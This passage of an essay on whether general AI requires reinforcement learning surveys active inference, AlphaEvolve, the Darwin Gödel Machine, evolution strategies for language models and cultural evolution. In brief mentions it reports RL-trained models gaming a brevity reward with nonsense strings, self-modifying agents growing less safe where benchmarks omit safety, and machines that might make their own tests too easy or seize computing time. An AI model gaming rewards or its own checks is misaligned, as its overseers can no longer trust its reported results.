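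The driver can use this formula on a morning when she has heard a rumour that the bridge is closed and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance it is true. Turning left gets her to work on time if the bridge is open and makes her late if it is closed. The ring road gets her there on time on 70 per cent of mornings, but she learns nothing about the bridge by taking it. Her preferences are 0.9 for being on time and 0.1 for being late, so the goal-seeking cost is −log 0.9 = 0.11 if she is on time and −log 0.1 = 2.30 if she is late.

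| Turn | Goal-seeking cost | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the bridge | 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.20 | log 2 = 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Right, to the ring road | 0.7 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 2.30 = 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

She turns left to find out whether the bridge is open, even though she is more likely to be late that way. The next morning she has nothing more to learn about the bridge. Turning left now has a G of 0.11 if it was open and 2.30 if it was closed, so she takes whichever road is better. The formula produces exploration and then stops it, without a separate rule for either.

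This is attractive, but the formula measures how much the agent learns, not whether the knowledge is useful. If the driver's model also included last night's lottery result, with a million equally likely outcomes, looking it up would provide an information gain of 13.8. That is far more than the 2.2 that separates being late from being on time, so she would stop to check the result even if doing so were certain to make her late. The model's designer prevents this by choosing which uncertainties to include.

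### When it is the same as maximising reward

Preferences can encode rewards. If the preferred probability of an observation is proportional to exp(reward/T), then −log p̃ equals −reward/T plus a constant, so a plan with a higher expected reward has a lower goal-seeking term. A smaller T makes rewards matter more compared with information.

Suppose the driver now cares much more about punctuality, with preferences of 0.999 for being on time and 0.001 for being late. The penalty for being late is then 6.91. Turning left has a G of 2.76 and turning right has a G of 2.07, so she takes the ring road. Someone who only wanted to maximise the chance of being on time would make the same choice.

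In *Reward maximization through discrete active inference*, Da Costa and colleagues (2023) worked out when the two approaches agree. With preferences of this kind, standard active inference chooses the best action according to Bellman's equation when it plans one step ahead, but not generally when it plans further. A recursive version, called sophisticated inference, can find the best actions over any finite number of steps.

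The standard and recursive versions differ in how they plan around information they don't have yet. Suppose the driver can listen to a traffic report before she leaves. The standard version compares fixed sequences, such as "listen, then turn left" and "listen, then turn right", which have a 50 and a 70 per cent chance of getting her to work on time. The recursive version also considers listening, then turning left if the bridge is open and right if it is closed, which has an 85 per cent chance. Research depends heavily on plans like this, because researchers usually try a special case to decide what to do next.

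So active inference and reward maximisation can lead to the same actions. Active inference still isn't RL in the sense used here, because an agent with fixed preferences can learn its world model by prediction and work out each plan afresh, with no reward changing a stored value. But planning afresh also means that active inference faces the horizon problem like any other planner. Sophisticated inference has to consider every possible observation as well as every action, so the number of possible futures grows even faster.

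*AXIOM*, from Heins and colleagues (2025), is one of the more impressive attempts to use active inference in a learning system. Like EMPA, the theory-building program that learned video games, AXIOM assumes that the world contains objects that move and affect each other. It adds new parts to its model when the existing ones don't explain an observation, and merges redundant parts. It learned ten simple games within 10,000 steps each, and did better on most of them than two strong deep RL programs with the same amount of practice.

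The researchers designed the games themselves, using simple coloured shapes that suit an object-based model, and points arrived within seconds of the action that earned them. AXIOM also learns from experience which events bring points, but its preference for points is fixed, so it is a borderline case of RL for the same reason as EMPA. It is good evidence that suitable assumptions can make learning much faster, but the games did not require it to choose its own goal or pursue one for long.

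### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes doubts that active inference will lead to a machine with general intelligence. He regards the human brain as proof that model-based RL can produce general intelligence, and is sceptical that anyone could build such a machine without a reward or value function. This argument won't persuade supporters of active inference, because they think their own theory describes how the brain works.

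Byrnes's more specific objection is to how a machine would acquire human preferences. A defender of active inference suggested to him that it could watch people and learn which actions and observations go together. It would then expect to behave as people do, and act accordingly. Byrnes doubted this because most of what people do is invisible, such as deciding what to think about. Even when a movement is visible, an observer may not know whether the person meant to make it or was pushed by a gust of wind. He also argued that the most important results, such as an invention nobody has made before, can't appear in any record of past behaviour.

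The first two problems may be manageable, since people write down some of their reasoning and language models have learned a great deal about human intentions from text. The third is harder, because a preference for "whatever people usually observe" would favour familiar results over new theorems. A machine could plausibly learn more general human preferences, such as those for understanding and recognition, and apply them to new cases. But it would then need to judge which unfamiliar project was likely to produce understanding.

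### An objective that lasts for years

In the robot experiments, people choose the goal and also show the robot what success looks like. *RoboJEPA* (2026) made its goal picture by running a prepared movement and placing the object in the gripper by hand. Nobody could have shown Wiles his goal this way in 1986, because a representation of the finished proof would have had to contain the proof.

A program could use a test instead of a picture, with a cost of 0 when proof-checking software accepts a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and 1 otherwise. This is a valid fixed objective, but it gives almost no guidance, because a blank page and a proof that lacks one lemma both have a cost of 1. The planner needs subgoals to make progress. LeCun calls the part of his design that would set them the most mysterious, and he leaves open how it could learn to divide a complex task into steps. According to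 Transformer, his company AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, and supporters hope that these models will eventually plan towards abstract goals such as entering a new market. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short and specific tasks.

Choosing to work on Fermat's Last Theorem in the first place is harder still. LeCun would include curiosity among the intrinsic costs, and active inference has an information-seeking term. Either could give a machine a reason to explore without an external task. But information gain is awkward to apply to mathematics. The theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, so an ideal reasoner would learn nothing from a proof. A real machine would have to treat its own future conclusions as observations and estimate how much each would change its beliefs. It would also need some other way to tell important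 results from trivial ones, as a proof checker would.

A designer could write general preferences into the machine that stayed fixed for as long as it ran, which is an advantage over a learner that discounts distant rewards. The machine would still have to estimate which unfinished ideas were likely to satisfy those preferences. Imitated judgement or a memory of earlier projects might be enough for this, but LeCun's design includes a critic, and if the critic learns from the machine's own successes and failures, the planner is using RL.

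## Evolutionary and cultural selection

A planner that can't search all the way to its goal has to use a value function to estimate where an unfinished idea will lead. Evolution doesn't need this estimate because it tries each candidate in full and selects on the results. If this process could produce new sciences, a machine might not need a value function. Some researchers think human culture made much of its progress in a similar way.

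### Vary, test, keep, repeat

An evolutionary algorithm starts with one or more candidates, such as programs, designs or sets of weights. It makes altered copies, tests each one, keeps those with the best scores, and repeats the process with those. A candidate's score is called its *fitness*.

Suppose a program has thirty yes-or-no settings, half of them wrong, and its fitness is the number it has right. An algorithm that flips one random setting at a time, and keeps the change only if fitness rises, needs about 100 tests on average to get all thirty right. It never identifies which settings were initially wrong. A learner that got separate feedback on each setting could correct all fifteen mistakes after a single test, which is the advantage of assigning credit to individual steps.

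Now suppose the program scores 1 if all thirty settings are right and 0 otherwise. Nearly every change leaves the score at 0, so the algorithm has no better version to select, and there are more than a billion combinations to try. RL has the same difficulty when every attempt at a problem fails. Both methods make behaviour more common when it gets better results, so both need some results to be better than others.

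Evolution handles delay well in one respect, because a candidate's final score reflects everything it did, whether the decisive step came a second or seven years before the end. But each generation has to wait for the previous one's scores, so eighty generations of seven-year projects would take 560 years.

### Language models as a source of variation

Random changes to a computer program usually break it, so for a long time evolution was a slow way to write software. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose the changes instead. The user describes the problem and provides a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs automatically. Gemini models read some of the better programs found so far and write altered versions, and the evaluator's scores determine which versions they work from next. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully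 Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can evolve several separate populations, called islands, to stop one early success from taking over.

AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The researchers tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of them and improved on it in 20 per cent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

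A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported 30 per cent fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and a power-grid model that found workable solutions 88 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent. These are the company's own figures, and neither announcement gives the cost of the computing. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system, built outside the company using the same approach, that equalled or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

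The human effort behind AlphaEvolve's results is easy to overlook. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions. An evaluator that doesn't require a bridge to have a road, for example, will accept a design without one. People therefore do part of the research by developing the scoring function.

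### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied a loop similar to AlphaEvolve's to the program that makes the improvements. The system begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and simple software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The agent reads records of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The researchers' program then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins an archive of possible parents. Agents with high scores and few offspring are the most likely to become parents, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

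After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 per cent for the original. It had acquired better editing tools and a habit of making several attempts and choosing among them. The language model's weights never changed. The researchers also tried disabling parts of the method, and repeated the experiment on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages:

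| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Complete method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Only the best agent so far becomes a parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a change lowered the score, and later changes more than made up for the loss. An algorithm that discarded every agent that scored lower than its parent would have lost that lineage. Evolution can therefore partly solve the problem of routes that begin badly by keeping some weaker candidates, whose descendants may improve. This doesn't require predicting which candidates are promising, but without such predictions, many of the tests fail.

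One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The versions that kept only the latest agent or used the original agent to make every change cost about $10,000 each, so the versions did not have equal budgets. Some improvements depended on the model and the tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced the older model, the software evolved on SWE-bench raised the SWE-bench score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the software evolved on Polyglot raised the Polyglot score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent.

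The method assumes that as an agent gets better at these tests, it also gets better at improving itself. That is reasonable for programming, since the agent improves itself by programming. In February 2026, however, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that if a benchmark leaves out something people care about, such as safety, repeated self-modification could make the agents steadily worse in that respect.

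### Evolving the weights of a language model

Evolution can also change the model itself. In an *evolution strategy*, a program makes many copies of a neural network, adds a little random noise to the weights of each, and scores the copies on a task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that helped and away from the noise that hurt:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Zₙ × εₙ)

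where εₙ is the noise added to copy n, Zₙ is how many standard deviations that copy scored above or below the average, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose there are two copies, one with a certain weight raised by 1 unit and the other with it lowered by 1. The first gets 60 per cent of the questions right and the second 40 per cent, so their Z values are +1 and −1. The average of (+1 × +1) and (−1 × −1) is 1, and the weight goes up by α.

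Most researchers assumed that this would be hopeless in a network with billions of weights. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, found that 30 copies per round were enough to train language models on the number game Countdown. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, the two usual RL algorithms:

| Model | Before training | Best RL result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
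| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |

In most cases the evolution strategy matched RL's performance with less than a fifth as many scored attempts. When the researchers rewarded short answers, models trained with GRPO, an RL method, sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsense symbols, while those trained with the evolution strategy did not.

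Later comparisons were less favorable to evolution. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that evolution and GRPO finished within 3 to 4 percentage points of each other, and did not reproduce evolution's large lead on Countdown. The results may differ because the teams set up GRPO differently. The paper also found that evolution made models lose earlier abilities. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, attribute this forgetting to training for too long on too few examples, and report that models mostly kept their other skills with suitable settings.

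Ba and colleagues also gave both methods equal computing power. GRPO raised the success rate on a single attempt by more, but evolution did better when models had 16 or 32 attempts. In 15 of 18 comparisons in the easier of two training set-ups, the model solved fewer problems in 16 and in 32 attempts after GRPO than before it. So evolution seems less prone to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found in RL. One reason may be that the copies differ in what they can do. If one copy solves a problem 20 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, one attempt from each has a 68 per cent chance of at least one success. Two attempts from a single model with the average rate of 40 per cent have a 64 per cent chance. But the final model has a single set of weights, so it keeps this advantage only if enough of the variety survives the averaging.

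Pretraining is much of the reason 30 copies can be enough. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that good variants are common near a large pretrained model's weights, and that on some tasks most random changes to the weights improve performance. But *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on school mathematics problems and found useful variants for only 12 of 18 models. On average, only a fifth of the 20 variants selected for each model still helped on new problems.

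Training a model from random weights takes far larger populations. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made the method about a hundred times faster by giving each copy noise with a simpler structure. This let them train a small language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per round. It reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte, slightly better than the 3.58 of a transformer trained in the ordinary way. But a model with a loss of 3.40 bits typically gives the right next character a probability of only about 9 per cent, so neither model could write much.

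### How much of this is free of RL

Evolution and RL differ little here. An evolution strategy uses a reward to change a model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, so under a strict reading of the definition it is RL. On average, its update moves the weights in a direction that increases a slightly smoothed version of the reward that GRPO is designed to maximise. GRPO has no critic and does not assign credit to single steps, so it lacks the features that usually distinguish RL from evolution. The main difference is that GRPO varies the answers of one model, while an evolution strategy varies the model itself. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) makes the same distinction.

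AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are clearer cases of evolution, since they keep or discard whole programs and leave the language model unchanged. But the models that write the changes may have been trained with RL, as most leading models now are, and some of the judgement in their proposals could come from that training. An engineer could test this by running AlphaEvolve's loop with a base model, the same evaluator and the same amount of computing. If it made nearly as much progress, the case for evolution without RL would be much stronger.

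In all these experiments, people also chose what counted as success. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that users typically supply AlphaEvolve's evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its own tools, but not the tests or the rule for choosing parents. None of these systems has had to decide whether a neglected question was worth years of work.

### The cost of searching for a learning algorithm

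Engineers could try to get open-ended learning out of evolution by evolving a *learning algorithm*, as natural selection did when it produced the brain. This requires an inner loop, in which each candidate spends its life learning, and an outer loop, in which the engineers compare the results and change the algorithm. Byrnes's separate objection is that the outer loop takes so much computation that people generally use it only to tune a handful of settings they already understand. He says even comparatively ambitious searches cover a space of about 100 bits.

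A hundred bits means a hundred yes-or-no choices, or about 10³⁰ possible algorithms. This is still far less information than the 80,000 bits in a 10-kilobyte file of source code, and a complete learning system usually needs many files.

The recent results suggest that the number of bits is a poor measure of a search's difficulty. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, has 112 billion bits, and Qiu and colleagues improved one with 30 copies per round. The resources each test requires and whether small improvements raise the score matter more. It also helps to have a good starting point and a language model that can propose sensible changes. Byrnes is discussing searches in which nobody has even a vague idea what to look for, whereas Qwen's weights and Gemini's programming ability had removed most of the uncertainty before these searches began.

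AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication comes closest to a counterexample. It rewrote an optimisation program, which then found the method with 48 multiplications. Google DeepMind says this took 15 successive changes, including to the optimiser, the starting weights and the loss function, which are all parts of a learning algorithm. So an outer loop can do more than adjust a handful of settings. But people supplied the program's basic structure, and gradient-based optimisation was already well understood.

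The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much this kind of search depends on a short inner loop. Its 80 candidates cost about $275 each because none of them had to train a language model. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions to rewrite their own training programs, but they left this out because it would take too much computing. If a learner needed the equivalent of twenty years' experience to show what it could do, and computers could run it at 100 times human speed, each test would take 2.4 months. Eighty generations would then take 16 years, however many candidates ran in parallel. Stopping the tests early would help only if the algorithms that learn fastest at first also end up performing best.

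Byrnes's objection therefore still applies to evolving a brain-like learner from scratch, though the search is now less limited than his figure suggests. Even if somebody succeeded, the result might not be an alternative to RL. Natural selection is a non-RL algorithm, and it built an animal brain in which dopamine can drive learning, so another search for good learning algorithms could well find RL again.

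### Designs that improve without being understood

People don't usually start from scratch either. Someone who builds a kayak copies one that works, perhaps changes something small, and passes the design on. Over many generations this can produce a boat that no single builder could have invented or fully explained. On this view, much of what looks like the product of individual intelligence comes from *cumulative culture*, in which people keep small improvements and add to them.

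In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Maxime Derex and colleagues (2019) tested this with a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could slide towards the hub or the rim. Participants worked in chains of five, and each had five tries at making the wheel go faster. The next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds, and continued from there.

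The wheel is faster when its weights are near the hub, which makes it easier to spin, and when its centre of mass is in the right place, which gives it a better start. The wheels became faster along the chains, but people late in a chain were no better than those at the beginning at judging which of two wheels would be faster.

In a second set of chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not noticeably change how quickly the wheels improved. Most theories dealt with only one of the two causes, and people who inherited one tended to explore only the arrangements it covered. They learned more about the cause in the theory and less about the other. A research field can narrow in the same way when students inherit a fashionable explanation along with its methods.

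The experiment is good evidence that a group can improve a design without anyone understanding it properly, but weaker evidence about human invention in general. The members of each chain had 25 tries between them, a reliable measure of speed and only four weights to move, so ordinary trial and error should have produced some progress. Someone working on an unfinished proof has no comparable measure of whether the last change helped.

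### What individuals still have to do

A defender of Byrnes can accept the result and reply that the wheels improved only because people moved the weights, noticed that one arrangement was faster and wanted to beat it. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes credits humanity's collective progress to the RL and planning in individual brains. The wheel experiment is compatible with the RL part of that claim, since a model-free learner also improves without knowing why. If anything, the participants' poor understanding counts against explanations that rely on a good world model.

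The cultural view is that people copy goal-directed behaviour instead of planning. A stronger form of it can also explain where that behaviour came from. People who happened to act that way were more successful, others admired and copied them, and the habit spread over thousands of years. But this explanation relies on people wanting others' approval and copying those with high status. If approval works as a reward, culture depends on RL in each person even when nobody plans very far ahead.

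Cultural selection still reduces how much any one person has to do, but in the part that remains, results come too late to guide the next step. Wiles inherited elliptic curves, modular forms and Ribet's theorem, and generations of mathematicians had already discarded most of the methods that led nowhere. His critic only had to be good enough to choose among the tools of his own time, rather than to find a route from ordinary arithmetic to his proof, but it had to keep choosing for seven years without a score.

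### A population of machines

If machines could accumulate knowledge as people do, a large group of them might make discoveries that no single machine could plan. The archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine is a very small example, because its best agent used tools that its ancestors had added one at a time. Machines would also have advantages over people passing knowledge along a chain, because they can copy a program exactly, test thousands of variants at once and read every earlier attempt.

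They might lack variety, though. A million copies of one language model were trained on the same text and will tend to make the same mistakes, so many of their proposals would be duplicates. Separate islands and large archives help preserve differences once they exist, but the machines need another source for those differences, which could be different training, experiences or goals.

The machines would also need something to select for. Human culture developed without a designed scoring function. Leaky boats sank, crops failed, and people disagreed about what was worth copying, which left room for a mathematician to spend seven years on a problem with no practical use. In the sealed box, there would be no engineer to write a new evaluator each time the machines opened up a new field. If the machines wrote their own, they could make the tests too easy. If they competed for computing time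 instead, selection would favour those best at getting it, which might not be those with the best ideas.
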